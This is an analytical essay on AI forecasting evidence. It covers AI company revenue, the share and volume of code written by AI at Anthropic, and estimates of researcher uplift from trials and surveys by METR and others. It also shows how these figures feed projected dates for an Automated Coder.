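This apparent acceleration can happen without any company's growth rate rising. Suppose one company earns $10 billion and triples its revenue every year, while a rival earns $1 billion and grows tenfold. Their combined revenue grows 3.6-fold in the first year, 4.8-fold in the second and 6.7-fold in the third, because the faster-growing company makes up a growing share of the total. Todd asked in the spring whether Anthropic would keep growing at its own pace after catching up with OpenAI or slow to the industry's. Anthropic's growth of a little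 under fourfold since late May looks more like a slowdown to the industry's pace. Because OpenAI's revenue was flat, the two companies' combined revenue rose by only about 8% in October, equivalent to 2.6-fold a year, half of Anthropic's rate for that month.

Computing power also limits revenue growth. If a company's computing power triples each year, it must earn 3.3 times as much from each chip every year to grow revenue tenfold annually, or 37 times as much after three years. Anthropic did something like this in the spring, when its revenue per dollar of computing costs rose by almost half between the first and second quarters. That rise accounts for nearly half of the second quarter's revenue growth on a logarithmic scale. The ratio fell by 17% in the third quarter, mainly because Anthropic rented $5 billion worth of computing power at short notice and high prices. The ratio isn't a profit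 margin, because the costs include research as well as serving customers, but its fall suggests that the spring increase was partly a one-off.

Buying more chips instead gets harder as the leading companies grow. Epoch AI finds that others still own most of the world's AI computing power, which has let Anthropic and OpenAI expand faster than the total supply. Within a few years they may hold a much larger share, and then they can grow only about as fast as the industry makes chips and builds data centres. The industry already invests almost $1 trillion a year in chips and data centres. Anthropic alone has committed to spend about $895 billion, nearly all of it on computing. Williams (2026) points out in *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* that the company needs annual revenue in the hundreds of billions to recoup spending on that scale. If revenue falls short, the companies will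 have less to spend on training, which would also slow the capability trends in the other forecasts.

### What the customers get

Revenue measures what customers pay, which can be quite different from what they gain. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, published in August, found that 37% of companies reported any effect of AI on their operating profit, the same share as before, even though spending on AI had since multiplied.

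The two facts are compatible. McKinsey's figure counts companies and doesn't measure the size of the effect, so it stays the same when a firm's gains rise from 1% of profit to 10%. Much of the new revenue also comes from a fairly small group of customers. Anthropic has more than 11,900 customers who paid at least $100,000 over the past year, up from about 950 a year earlier, and around 250 who paid over $10 million. Existing customers' spending grew ninefold while total revenue grew twelvefold, so they account for roughly three-quarters of current revenue if the ninefold figure covers all of them. Competition can also lead firms to pass their savings on to customers as lower prices, in which case AI is useful but doesn't show up in profits.

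Some people go further and argue that slow economic effects should lengthen AGI timelines. If AI could do most of what an employee does, companies could profit from it with little reorganisation, as they do from a good new hire. Most companies see no effect, which suggests that today's models still lack something important for ordinary work. This fits the models' poor results on messy tasks in METR's and Epoch's tests, and it is a fair reason to expect a TED-AI later, since a TED-AI must be able to do nearly all remote jobs.

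Low AI revenue is a much weaker reason to expect a later date for an Automated Coder. AI could automate the programming at one AI company while insurers and hospitals are still negotiating their software contracts. The company's staff know the models well, and nobody has to persuade them to try a new one. For that milestone, a forecaster would learn more from how much of AI companies' own work AI already does than from profits from AI elsewhere.

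## The share of code written by AI, and what it says about research

In March 2025, Dario Amodei predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. He said it might be writing essentially all code within twelve months, although programmers would still have to specify what they wanted and make the overall design decisions. Coding is a large part of AI research, so a company where AI writes almost all the code sounds close to having an Automated Coder.

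Six months later Amodei said that Claude was writing "70, 80, 90%" of Anthropic's code. In October he told an interviewer that his prediction was "absolutely true" within Anthropic, then narrowed this to "many teams" when the interviewer asked whether he meant all the code. Ryan Greenblatt concluded in Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* that the claim was false. Using public statements and private conversations with employees, he estimated that AI wrote more like 50% of merged lines across the company. (Merged lines are those added to a codebase that other employees use or that the company might deploy.) A minority of teams had reached about 90%. The company's share was probably closer to 90% than to 50% if one also counted scripts that people run once and throw away.

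Greenblatt expected Anthropic to reach 90%, on a reasonable definition, 9 to 15 months after the prediction (December 2025 to June 2026). *When AI builds itself*, an Anthropic essay from June 2026, reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged as of May, up from low single digits before Claude Code came out in February 2025. In a footnote, Anthropic explains that its leaders' figure of 90% or more also includes scripts and experimental code. It considers the 80% conservative because its tracking misses some of Claude's lines and because other automatic tools wrote some of the rest. Amodei's prediction was therefore several months too early for his own company, and it was much less accurate if applied to all software, as many people understood it.

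For OpenAI, the claims come from individuals. In *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100% of their code*, Nolan (2026) reported in January on engineers at both companies. One was Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, who hadn't written any code for more than two months, but the person in charge of a coding tool is hardly a typical programmer. Al-Sibai, in *What Actually Happens When Programmers Use AI Is Hilarious*, mentions that Google's chief executive had put his company's share at 25% by mid-2025, a figure too old to compare with Anthropic's for 2026.

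Even figures from the same month may not be comparable, because companies can count different things. Suppose a programmer accepts a ten-line suggestion from an AI, rewrites six of the lines and merges the result. A company that counts accepted suggestions would credit the AI with ten lines, while one that counts only the AI's unchanged lines in the merged code would credit it with four. Counting characters instead of lines could give a different share again.

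The share of code written by AI also depends on the kind of software. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Says AI Now Writes 90% of Its Code* reports that in about a quarter of the start-ups in Y Combinator's winter 2025 group, AI had written at least 95% of the code. Anthropic's share was barely above zero at the start of that winter. The start-ups were presumably writing small new programs from scratch, which is much easier to hand over to an AI than changing a large existing codebase. Their higher share didn't mean they were ahead of Anthropic in automating research.

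### Why a high share can go with a small gain

If people keep writing as much code by hand as before, and AI's code is added to that, an AI share of *s* means that total code has grown by a factor of 1 ÷ (1 − *s*). A 50% share means twice as much code, and a 90% share means ten times as much. Amodei said in 2025 that teams with AI writing 90% of their code were roughly ten times as productive, the same factor this formula gives. But if AI only writes lines that people would otherwise have typed, total code doesn't grow, whatever the share.

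Anthropic seems to have been much nearer the second case in late 2025. Redwood Research points out that Anthropic's employees reported a speed-up of only 20–40% at a time when AI was probably already writing most of the code they committed.

A hypothetical working day shows how this can happen. A programmer works for ten hours, three of them typing code and seven designing, reading, testing and talking to colleagues. AI takes over 90% of the typing, which saves 2.7 hours, but writing instructions and checking the results adds an hour. The same work now takes 8.3 hours, so productivity rises by about 20%. Greenblatt adds that AI makes it easy to produce very low-value code, which raises AI's share of code much more than it increases useful output. Employees may also use AI more than is efficient because they want to learn how to use it or test their company's product.

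If AI mostly replaces programmers' typing, it can write 90% of their code at the same quality with only a small gain in productivity. A reader of Greenblatt's post objected that if programmers are responsible for the quality of what they merge, and AI writes 90% of it, they should be at least four times as productive. That would follow if programmers still wrote as much code themselves as before.

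The share also stops being informative near 100%. Code per person at Anthropic rose from 2.5 times its old level in the last quarter of 2025 to 8 times in the second quarter of 2026. AI was already writing most of the code at the start of that period, so its share can't have doubled, but the amount of code per person more than tripled. An increase from 98% to 99% halves the share written by people, but a company with gaps in its tracking couldn't detect it.

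Even if AI wrote 100% of a company's code, that wouldn't mean the company had an Automated Coder. Compilers have written nearly all machine code for decades, and programmers moved on to writing the code that compilers translate. Greenblatt thought that even if AI really wrote 90% of code, research engineering would be far from fully automated. In October 2025, his median forecast for full automation of research engineering was around the start of 2032.

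### Eight times as much code

The quantity of code is in one respect a better indicator than the share written by AI, because it has no ceiling. Anthropic reports that its typical engineer merged 8 times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The amount had been flat from 2021 to 2024. It began to rise in 2025, when Claude could run code instead of just suggesting it, and rose faster in 2026 as models worked on their own for longer.

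The 8× figure also suggests that the true share was probably well above 80%. If Claude wrote exactly 80% of the code, people would be writing 20% of eight times the old amount, or 1.6 times as much as before. That's hard to believe when some employees say they haven't written code for months. At a 95% share, people would be writing 0.4 times the old amount, which is much more plausible.

Anthropic says that the 8× figure is "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because it measures quantity and not quality. Figures from outside the company also suggest that large amounts of code have become easier to produce. GitHub, the site that hosts most of the world's software projects, recorded about a billion commits (saved changes to code) in 2025. By mid-2026 it was recording 275 million a week, about 14 times the 2025 weekly average. The output of useful software is unlikely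 to have grown that much.

Anthropic says it doesn't reward people for the number of lines they write, but other companies do set targets of this sort. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a software company whose chief technology officer decided in June 2025 that each engineer should merge twice as many pull requests (bundles of changes submitted for review). An engineer can meet a target like that by splitting one change into two.

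Some of Anthropic's extra code is clearly useful. In April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand, and the engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to make them. But Anthropic had put off that work, presumably because it wasn't worth four years of an engineer's time. Counting it as four years of output therefore exaggerates what the company gained.

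### From code to research

Forecasters want to know researcher uplift, the factor by which AI raises a researcher's total useful output. In a note for METR, Kwa tried to estimate it from the 8× figure. The note gives his own opinion, and he says others at METR disagree. He also says that Claude checked the mathematics but no other person did.

He starts with a standard formula from economics, the Cobb–Douglas production function:

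research output = code^*β* × other work^(1 − *β*)

Here *β* is the share of their time that researchers spent coding before AI. Kwa uses 50%, roughly the median of what people he asks find reasonable. He also assumes, pessimistically, that AI helps only with code, so the amount of other work stays the same. Eight times as much code then gives a researcher uplift of 8^0.5, or about 2.8, with each of the three doublings in code raising research output by 41%.

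The uplift depends heavily on *β*. It is exactly 2 if researchers used to spend a third of their time coding, 1.7 if they spent a quarter, and 4 if they spent two thirds. Kwa says he is very unsure about *β* and fixes it at 50% for simplicity.

The formula also assumes a particular relation between code and other work. They might be complements, like left and right shoes, so that more code is of little use unless researchers also do more thinking and planning. Or they might be substitutes, like butter and margarine, so that a researcher can run many quick experiments instead of thinking hard about which one to run. One would expect this to change the answer a lot, but Kwa finds that it hardly does. Here are three cases, all with eight times as much code:

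| Relation between code and other work | Coding speed-up per hour | Time now spent coding | Researcher uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complements (elasticity 0.5) | 23 times | 17% | 2.75 |
| Cobb–Douglas (elasticity 1) | 8 times | 50% | 2.83 |
| Substitutes (elasticity 2) | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.91 |

The elasticity measures how easily coding and other research work can replace each other. If they are complements, researchers soon have all the code they can use and move their time to other work. AI must then have made coding extremely fast for them to produce eight times as much code in a third of the time, and they benefit mostly from the hours this frees. If they are substitutes, researchers spend most of their day coding, so a much smaller speed-up per hour explains the same quantity of code. The extra code is worth more in this case, which almost offsets the smaller speed-up.

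They cancel out by coincidence. Kwa shows that the elasticity has no effect when code output has grown by a factor of *e*², about 7.4, and 8 happens to be close to that. If code output reached 20 times the old level, the same equations would give an uplift of 3.4 for complements and 6.0 for substitutes. Forecasters therefore can't expect the formula to stay reliable as they put in newer, larger code figures.

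Kwa also uses the 8× figure to rule out very strong complementarity. If research needed code and other work in fixed proportions, even free and instant coding would only let researchers move the half of their time they spend on coding to the other work, so code and research output could at most double. An elasticity of 0.3 would require AI to speed up coding 114-fold, with researchers spending 3.5% of their time on it, which Kwa finds implausibly low. But the argument depends on researchers writing code only when it is the best use of their time. If they also write it because it has become easy, they could produce eight times as much code even when the rest of the work strictly limits research output.

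### Reasons to lower the estimate

AI probably speeds up work on low-stakes code, such as a quick chart, more than work on code that controls an expensive training run. When Kwa splits code into two kinds and assumes a much smaller speed-up for the important kind, researcher uplift falls to between 2.3 and 2.7.

AI may also use more lines to do the same thing. In a METR trial with early 2025 models, ten developers wrote on average 1.83 times as many lines for tasks they completed with AI as for tasks they completed without it. Kwa calls this central estimate sketchy, and its 95% interval runs from 1.22 to 2.57. Dividing 8 by 1.83 leaves 4.4 times as much code. The simple formula then gives an uplift of 2.1, and the version with two kinds of code gives 1.8 to 2.1.

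Kwa doubts that wordiness accounts for much more than a factor of two. Most of Anthropic's code already came from AI when code per person was 2.5 times the old level, and by his account newer models aren't much wordier than earlier ones, so the later rise to 8 times must be mostly real. But researchers who produce code that fast may no longer have time to read it, and unread code can easily become bloated.

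Much of the extra code may also do something new but barely useful. Kwa's examples from METR include a tool that draws a project's tasks and their dependencies, and a complete reworking of a project's statistics for one sanity check. He argues that such code must have some value. If AI makes a job 25 times faster and someone chooses to spend an hour on it, the result should be worth at least an hour of that person's time, or a twenty-fifth of the time the job would have taken by hand. This again assumes that people choose sensibly, and Kwa concedes that they may write code because it's fun.

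Kwa considers some other problems unlikely to matter. For example, Anthropic's average covers everyone who contributed code in the previous twelve months, so it would rise if occasional contributors dropped out, but there is little reason to think many did. His overall estimate is an uplift of about 2.5 from coding agents alone. If AI also made all other research work 1.3 times as fast, the simple formula would give 3.2 instead of 2.8. These figures don't measure the pace of progress, which also depends on computing power.

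### When people have to check the code

Kwa had to infer what the code was worth, but economists have tried to measure it at ordinary software companies. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) uses records from Jellyfish, which sells software for tracking engineering teams. The August version covers 718 firms and about 300 million events, such as code changes, calendar entries and completed tasks, from January 2021 to March 2026. Firms adopted AI coding agents at different times, partly because some take longer over security checks and legal approval. Chen and Stratton compared the change in output at firms that had adopted agents with the change at firms that hadn't yet. The difference between them is the effect of the agents, provided that output in the two groups would otherwise have changed in the same way.

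Agents increased lines of code added by 30% and pull requests by 23%. But Chen and Stratton found no statistically significant increase in finished work, which they measured by the number of issues resolved (tasks whose code is in use) and projects completed. They could rule out an increase of more than 12%. They also predicted how long an engineer would need for each issue, and found no sign that issues had become bigger.

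The extra code piled up in review, where a colleague reads each change before it is merged. Slashdot's *AI Coding Agents Generate More Code, But Not More Software* (2026), which quotes an October Ars Technica report on the study, says the time between submitting a change and merging it rose by 49%. Reviewers left 35% more comments, and the share of changes they sent back for revision nearly doubled. About 80% of the firms used some form of AI review by March 2026, but AI wrote only 23% of the review comments.

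The October headlines are now slightly out of date. Chen and Stratton revised the paper on 14 November with data up to August 2026, and Woodruff (2026), in *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News*, describes the new results:

| Change after adopting agents | August version | November version |
|---|---|---|
| Firms in the study | 718 | 655 |
| Lines of code | +30% | +44% |
| Pull requests | +23% | +36% |
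| Issues resolved | No significant change | +14% (borderline) |
| Time for a change to get through review | +49% | +56% |

Based on newer data, finished work may have increased after all, though by much less than the amount of code. Woodruff had expected reviewers to start approving changes with little scrutiny, but at these firms they read more carefully, and the number of reported bugs didn't rise significantly. He suspects that firms paying for engineering analytics are more disciplined than most.

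If finished work grows as a power of code, as in Kwa's formula, the 14% gain from 44% more code implies an exponent of about 0.35, compared with the 0.5 he used. Eight times as much code would then mean about 2.1 times as much finished work. This extrapolates far from a borderline result, so the agreement with his estimate after correcting for wordiness may be luck.

A second study, *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026), found that gains from AI shrink at each step between writing software and releasing it. According to IT Brew, the study covered more than 100,000 developers on GitHub. Agents that work alongside the developer raised lines of code by 741%, to 8.4 times the previous amount, which is about as much growth as Anthropic's. They raised pull requests by 65% and releases by only 20%. The study also found moderately more new apps on four large app marketplaces,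 but no increase in total use. Demirer and his colleagues estimate an elasticity of 0.25 between AI and human effort. This isn't quite the quantity in Kwa's table, but it suggests complementarity as strong as he thought he could rule out.

Releases are an imperfect measure, because a developer can put more into each one. There is also good reason to expect more of the gain to survive in research, where people can often run a quick experiment without a colleague reading every line, than in commercial software, where a bug can affect thousands of customers. Still, if the line count is the only evidence available, a 20% increase from so much code makes Kwa's 2.5 look optimistic.

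Anthropic, too, reports that human code review became a bottleneck as its staff produced more code, and that its staff now have far more ideas and tools than the company can pursue. O'Reilly reports that Fiona Fung, a director of engineering for Claude Code, said in a June 2026 talk that writing code rarely slows her team down any more, but verification, review and security do.

The review bottleneck matters less for forecasts if AI can also do the reviewing. Anthropic already has Claude check every proposed change, and estimates that this check would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its chatbot's website. Woodruff reports that Chen and Stratton simulated the next five years with and without faster review. In their simulation, software output rises 58% by 2031 and levels off if review stays as slow as it is now, but rises 341% if review speeds up as fast as coding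 does. The small gain in finished work today is therefore poor evidence that the gain will stay small.

### Counting research tasks instead of lines

Even perfect code review wouldn't automate research taste. Anthropic tested Claude on a small part of that skill, using 129 moments in real research sessions where an employee had taken an unhelpful detour. It showed Claude the work up to that point and asked for the next step. A second copy of Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, judged whether the model or the employee had made the better choice. It preferred Opus 4.5's choice 51% of the time and, about five months later, Mythos Preview's 64% of the time.

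The test favors the model because Anthropic picked moments when people had chosen badly. On 127 other moments, when the person's next step was strong, Claude's suggestions won only about 20% of the time. The improvement between models is still informative, since both were tested on the same moments, but the results don't show that Claude has better judgment than Anthropic's researchers.

An indicator that covers all kinds of research tasks would be more useful than a count of lines of code. In September 2026, AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) reported that Anthropic had proposed three public metrics for tracking AI development, including how much AI is building its own next version. Anthropic has also published a graph that groups its research and development tasks by how far AI has automated them and shows how the percentage at each level has changed over time. In November 2026, Lifland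 and colleagues extended the trends in this graph, which gave an arrival date of late 2027 for a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR).

This measure is closer to the milestone than any count of code. It treats a task that AI completes by itself differently from one where AI only helps, regardless of how many lines of code each involves, and it can include tasks without any code. But someone at the company has to decide what a task is and how much each one matters. Tasks also change as AI takes over the old ones. If engineers now spend their days reviewing AI's code, reviewing is a new task that people still do, and a list drawn up a year earlier might miss it.

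Like the share of code, the percentage of automated tasks has a ceiling, and the forecast date depends on how the trend behaves near it. Suppose AI can do 20% of research tasks without help now and 40% in six months. From that point, a straight line reaches 90% in 15 months and 99% in 18. An S-shaped curve through the same two points reaches 90% in 16 months but takes 31 to reach 99%. The two curves are almost impossible to tell apart until most of the work is automated, but they reach 99% more than a year apart. A slow finish like this would make late 2027 too early for a SAR. Lifland and colleagues' extrapolation also leaves out any acceleration from automation itself, which would bring the date forward.

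## Trials and surveys of how much AI speeds up programmers

Randomized trials measure coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a programmer's coding, by comparing how long programmers take on tasks with and without AI. Estimates based on lines of code also require a guess about how much the extra lines are worth.

### The trial that found a slowdown

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes the best-known trial, which METR ran between February and June 2025. METR recruited 16 developers who had worked on their large open-source projects for five years on average. Each developer listed real tasks their project needed, such as bug fixes or new features, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether the developer could use AI on that task.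 Most developers used Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet inside Cursor, a code editor with AI features. The trial covered 246 tasks of about two hours each. Because the developers defined the tasks before the coin flip, AI couldn't improve the result by producing longer code or splitting one task into several.

The developers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI. They had expected it to cut their time by 24%, and after the trial they still thought it had cut it by 20%. Specialists in economics and machine learning were even further off, forecasting cuts of 39% and 38% respectively.

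Screen recordings show that with AI, developers spent less of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing prompts, waiting for answers, checking them and sitting idle. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. Although they misjudged how AI affected their speed, their forecasts of which tasks would take longest correlated well with the actual times.

The slowdown is now mostly of historical interest, because the models are long out of date and programmers who know a million-line codebase by heart are among the hardest for an AI to help. Becker and colleagues thought that developers on small new projects, or in unfamiliar code, might well have gained a lot. The lasting result is the gap between the developers' perceived and measured speed. They believed AI had cut their time by 20%, an uplift of 1.25x, but it had increased their time by 19%, an uplift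 of 0.84x, so they overestimated their speed by a factor of about 1.5.

### Why the follow-up couldn't settle it

METR started a second trial with newer tools in August 2025 and reported the results in February (METR, 2026). Ten of the original developers returned and 47 new ones joined, and together they completed more than 800 tasks. The returning developers took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new developers took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. These central estimates correspond to uplifts of 1.22x and 1.04x.

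Neither interval rules out a slowdown, but METR thinks the true gain was probably larger than the raw numbers. Many developers no longer wanted to do half their work without AI, even for pay, so the trial lost some of the people who expected to gain most. Of those who did take part, between 30% and 50% told METR that they hadn't submitted some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One developer avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without.

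A hypothetical developer has ten tasks that each take five hours by hand. AI doesn't help with seven of them and cuts the other three to half an hour each. This reduces the total from 50 hours to 36.5, an uplift of 1.37x. If the developer keeps those three tasks out of the trial, METR measures no uplift.

METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably put off more people. One developer finished none of the tasks assigned to the no-AI group. Task times were also hard to measure, because a developer who works on one task while an agent works on another can't easily say how long either took. This problem affects people who run several agents at once, the group forecasters would most like to know about.

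METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says the data suggest "material acceleration" from newer models. This is a reasonable reading of the direction of the change, but METR calls the trial only very weak evidence of its size. METR has considered shorter trials with higher pay, and trials that give everyone the same fixed tasks. It could also assign each developer to use AI for everything or for nothing, but then even more of AI's keenest users would refuse to take part.

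### Asking people what AI is worth to them

Surveys cost little and can cover people who would never join a trial. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, including 87 software engineers, 71 researchers and 129 academics and PhD students. It asked how much longer their tasks would have taken without AI, and the median answer was 3x. It also asked in three different ways how much more valuable AI made their work, and the median answers ranged from 1.4x to 2x.

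AI's effect on speed can differ from its effect on value because people take on new tasks when AI makes them faster. METR gives the example of an academic who spends a tenth of the week using AI to build a website that would have taken 30 times as long by hand. If AI did nothing for the other nine tenths, the week's work would have taken 3.9 times as long without AI. But the academic would never have built the website by hand, and the website may be worth very little. METR was surprised that the gap between speed and value wasn't larger.

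Two of the value questions should have given roughly the same number in different forms, but they didn't. Seven people reported at least 10x on two or more value questions. METR could inspect public work from two of them, and it concluded that both were exaggerating. METR's own employees reported lower gains than any other group in the survey. METR leans towards thinking that its employees were more realistic, because they knew about the 2025 trial, but it admits that they may have overcorrected.

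About 2% of the people METR emailed replied, and people who finish a long survey about AI may have unusual views on it. But the median respondent said they would give up 29% of their salary to keep AI tools for a month, which suggests that respondents meant what they said. METR considers this weak evidence too, partly because it used an AI model to estimate the salaries.

### What Anthropic's staff report

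Anthropic surveys its own staff, whose productivity matters most to these forecasts, and the gains they report have grown quickly. The *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, from September 2025, lists six researchers' estimates of 15%, 20%, 20%, 30%, 40% and about 100%, for a median speedup of 1.25x. A seventh researcher gave no number. Seven months later, Anthropic asked its technical staff about Claude Mythos Preview, and the geometric mean of their estimates was about 4x, with a wide spread.

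In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Greenblatt said he didn't believe the 4x figure and complained that Anthropic hadn't published the question and that "productivity uplift" could mean several things. One meaning is how much longer last week's tasks would have taken without AI, which is METR's speed question. Another is how much faster everyone at the company would have to work, including in meetings, to make up for losing AI. The academic's website raises the first number a lot and the second hardly at all. Greenblatt's rough guess for the second was 1.55x, or 1.75x for research engineering alone. If he became convinced that it really was 4x, his median forecast for the time until an Automated Coder (AC) would fall from four years to about 1.3.

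Anthropic was also cautious about its figure, saying that a gain in individual productivity doesn't translate one-for-one into faster research. In a separate survey about the same model, Mythos, one of 18 employees thought it could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer. Four more gave it a 50% chance of being able to do so after three months of work on the software around it.

METR had already criticised an earlier replacement survey in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (May 2026), which concerns Opus 4.6 and not the 4x figure. Anthropic had asked 16 employees whether the model could soon do an entry-level researcher's job, and it used their answers as its main evidence that AI wasn't close to automating research. The most sceptical answer available was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so someone who put the chance at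 45% had to give the same answer as someone who put it at zero. Respondents could tell from the survey's title and introduction that Anthropic would use it to decide whether the model had crossed a safety threshold, and one table covered abilities "that we don't expect to see".

Five employees at first gave more worrying answers. Anthropic contacted them and then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold, although one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low, but based this on other evidence. After its own trials, METR also doubted that people can give well-calibrated answers about how AI affects their work.

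These biases have opposite effects. Employees who overestimate how much time AI saves them will report too much uplift, while a survey designed to rule out a danger tends to collect answers that make the model look weak. The same correction therefore won't work for both kinds of survey.

### Does a constant bias cancel out?

The AI Futures Project accepts that Anthropic's staff probably overestimate their uplift, but argues that this doesn't matter much for the growth rate unless the bias has been growing too. To measure growth, it subtracts 1 from the uplift, because an AI that doesn't help has an uplift of 1. By this measure, the reported gain rose from 0.25 to 3 in seven months, a twelvefold increase.

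Whether a constant bias cancels depends on what stays constant:

| How staff misjudge | True uplift behind "1.25x" | True uplift behind "4x" | Doubling time of (uplift − 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| They don't | 1.25x | 4x | 2.0 months |
| They always double the gain | 1.13x | 2.5x | 2.0 months |
| They always overstate their speed by a fifth | 1.04x | 3.3x | 1.2 months |
| They always overstate their speed by half | 0.83x | 2.7x | None, since AI slowed them down at first |
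| They double the gain at first and quadruple it later | 1.13x | 1.75x | 2.7 months |

The argument works exactly only in the second row, where people exaggerate the gain itself by a fixed factor. An error of the size found in the 2025 trial belongs in the fourth row, where the true uplift starts below 1 and has no doubling time. Even so, a constant bias of that kind would mean that growth had been faster than it looked. A growing bias would make growth look faster than it was. If the exaggeration doubled between two surveys, they would show one more doubling than really occurred.

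There is some evidence that the bias from treating speed gains as value gains is growing. METR thinks the two were similar in its early 2025 trial, because AI hadn't yet changed which tasks people did. A year later, its survey respondents reported a speed gain of 2 (3x minus 1) and a value gain of at most 1. These were different people, but if a twofold gap opened in a year, anyone who treats answers about speed as answers about value would count one doubling that didn't happen. Kwa also expects the distortion from people writing code for fun to worsen as uplift rises.

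The start and end of Anthropic's trend also come from different measurements. The 1.25x is the median of six answers from people chosen because they were among the company's heaviest users of Claude Code. The 4x is a geometric mean from what METR describes as a Slack poll of 130 people. The geometric mean of the six earlier answers is 1.35x, which would lengthen the doubling time from 2.0 months to 2.3. Anthropic also surveyed 132 engineers and researchers. The AI Report's *Anthropic Study Reveals AI's Impact on Its Own Engineers' Productivity* dates that survey to August 2025 and puts the reported gain at 50%. Starting the trend from that survey gives a doubling time of 3.1 months.

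The surveys in between are even noisier. Staff reported a mean uplift of more than 3x for Opus 4.5 but about 2.5x for Opus 4.6, although the later model was better. Each survey had fewer than 20 respondents, so one very high answer can raise the mean a lot. Answers in the second survey ranged from a 30% to a 700% gain.

METR's survey points to slower growth. Its median respondent recalled an uplift in value of 1.3x in March 2025, reported 2x for March 2026 and expected 2.5x in March 2027. Over the past year, the gain above 1x doubled about every 7 months, and the respondents' forecasts imply it will take 20 months to double again. Few respondents work at leading AI companies, and they may misremember the past, but the same people answered the same question for all three dates.

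The AI Futures Project doesn't use the two-month figure either. Mythos came seven months after Sonnet 4.5, but it was above Anthropic's earlier capability trend, so the forecasters treated it as if it had arrived when the trend would have reached that level, about a year after Sonnet 4.5. With this adjustment, the survey gives a doubling time of 3.5 months for uplift. Kokotajlo's median is longer, at 5 months, partly because Lifland and Greenblatt both have the sense that uplift is growing more slowly than the adjusted survey implies.

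### From uplift to a date

The AI Futures Project's simple uplift model needs three inputs and uses the same formula as any other exponential trend:

time to AC = doubling time × log2((uplift at AC − 1) ÷ (uplift now − 1))

Kokotajlo's median estimates in August 2026 were an uplift of 2x now, a doubling time of 5 months and an uplift of 20x when the AC arrives. The gain has to rise from 1 to 19, which is 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months. That gives May 2028. Changing one input at a time gives these dates:

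| Change | Doublings left | Months | Date of AC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.2 | 21 | May 2028 |
| Uplift is 4x now | 2.7 | 13 | September 2027 |
| Uplift is 1.2x now | 6.6 | 33 | May 2029 |
| Uplift is 1.04x now | 8.9 | 44 | April 2030 |
| AC needs 32x | 5.0 | 25 | September 2028 |
| Gain doubles every 3.5 months | 4.2 | 15 | November 2027 |
| Gain doubles every 7 months | 4.2 | 30 | February 2029 |

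The values for current uplift all come from evidence that Kokotajlo considered. He treats 1.04x, METR's result for its new developers, as roughly a lower bound. The 1.2x is close to METR's result for returning developers, and the 4x comes from Anthropic's survey. He also had a private estimate from Greenblatt of 1.7x for AI research as a whole, which suggests a higher figure for coding alone.

Uncertainty about the current uplift affects the forecast more than uncertainty about the threshold, which is almost the reverse of the situation with time horizons, where forecasters know the current value fairly well and argue about the threshold. Raising the uplift threshold from 20x to 32x, the figure that the full AI Futures Model implies, delays the forecast by less than four months. Lowering the current uplift from 1.2x to 1.04x delays it by almost a year, although no programmer could notice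 a difference that small. The formula subtracts 1 from the uplift, which makes it very sensitive when uplift is close to 1. This should matter less as uplift grows, because the difference between 8x and 10x would change the forecast by less than two months.

A constant bias also affects the arrival date. If programmers always report twice the true gain, the growth rate is right but the starting point is one doubling too high, so the AC arrives 5 months later than the formula implies.

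In the full model, growth speeds up as the AC approaches, because fewer coding tasks remain that people do better than AI and because automated research brings stronger models sooner. In a comment on the AI Futures Project's August update, a reader quoted Kokotajlo's results from the full model. The uplift-based median was October 2027, with an 80% interval from November 2026 to May 2031. That median is seven months earlier than the simple formula's.

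### Can a speed-up show when programmers become unnecessary?

Another reader doubted that uplift measures the right thing, because a company with no programmers would still get nothing from AI that makes every programmer 20 times as fast. Someone replied under the same post that AI is gradually taking over more of the work, so uplift does indicate how close it is to doing all of it.

If AI does its part of the coding instantly, uplift is 1 divided by the share of work left to people, so people still do half the work at 2x and 5% at 20x. Starting from 2x, each doubling of the gain (uplift minus 1) brings uplift to 3x, 5x, 9x and 17x, and the human share falls to 33%, 20%, 11% and 6%. The reply therefore assumes that AI will keep removing nearly half of the remaining human work, including the parts that have been hardest to automate. If the last 5% needs somebody who understands what the company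 wants, uplift stops at 20x and the company still needs its programmers. The full model rules this out by assumption, because its automated share of coding levels off above 100%.

I think the reply is right about the direction but too confident about the last few per cent. Going from 2x to 10x would be good evidence that an AC was near, but much weaker evidence of whether the remaining work would take three months or three years.

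Knowing the coding uplift is not enough to determine how much research speeds up. Suppose researchers spent half their time coding before AI, and AI speeds up only their coding. In Kwa's equations, a 20x coding uplift then raises a researcher's output 2.7-fold if code and other work are complements, and 10.5-fold if they are substitutes. Kwa therefore prefers to start from the amount of code people produce, which also reflects how much they want more code.

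### Better than time horizons, but harder to measure

The AI Futures Project prefers uplift mainly because it has a clearer idea of how much uplift an AC requires. The time horizons that Kokotajlo thought an AC might need span ten doublings. For uplift, even a range from 10x to 100x spans only three and a half doublings, which would take 17 months at Kokotajlo's rate. The forecasters also expect the uplift trend to stay close to exponential until shortly before the AC, so the dispute about superexponential growth matters much less. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's April update had already called a solid uplift trend "significantly better" than METR's.

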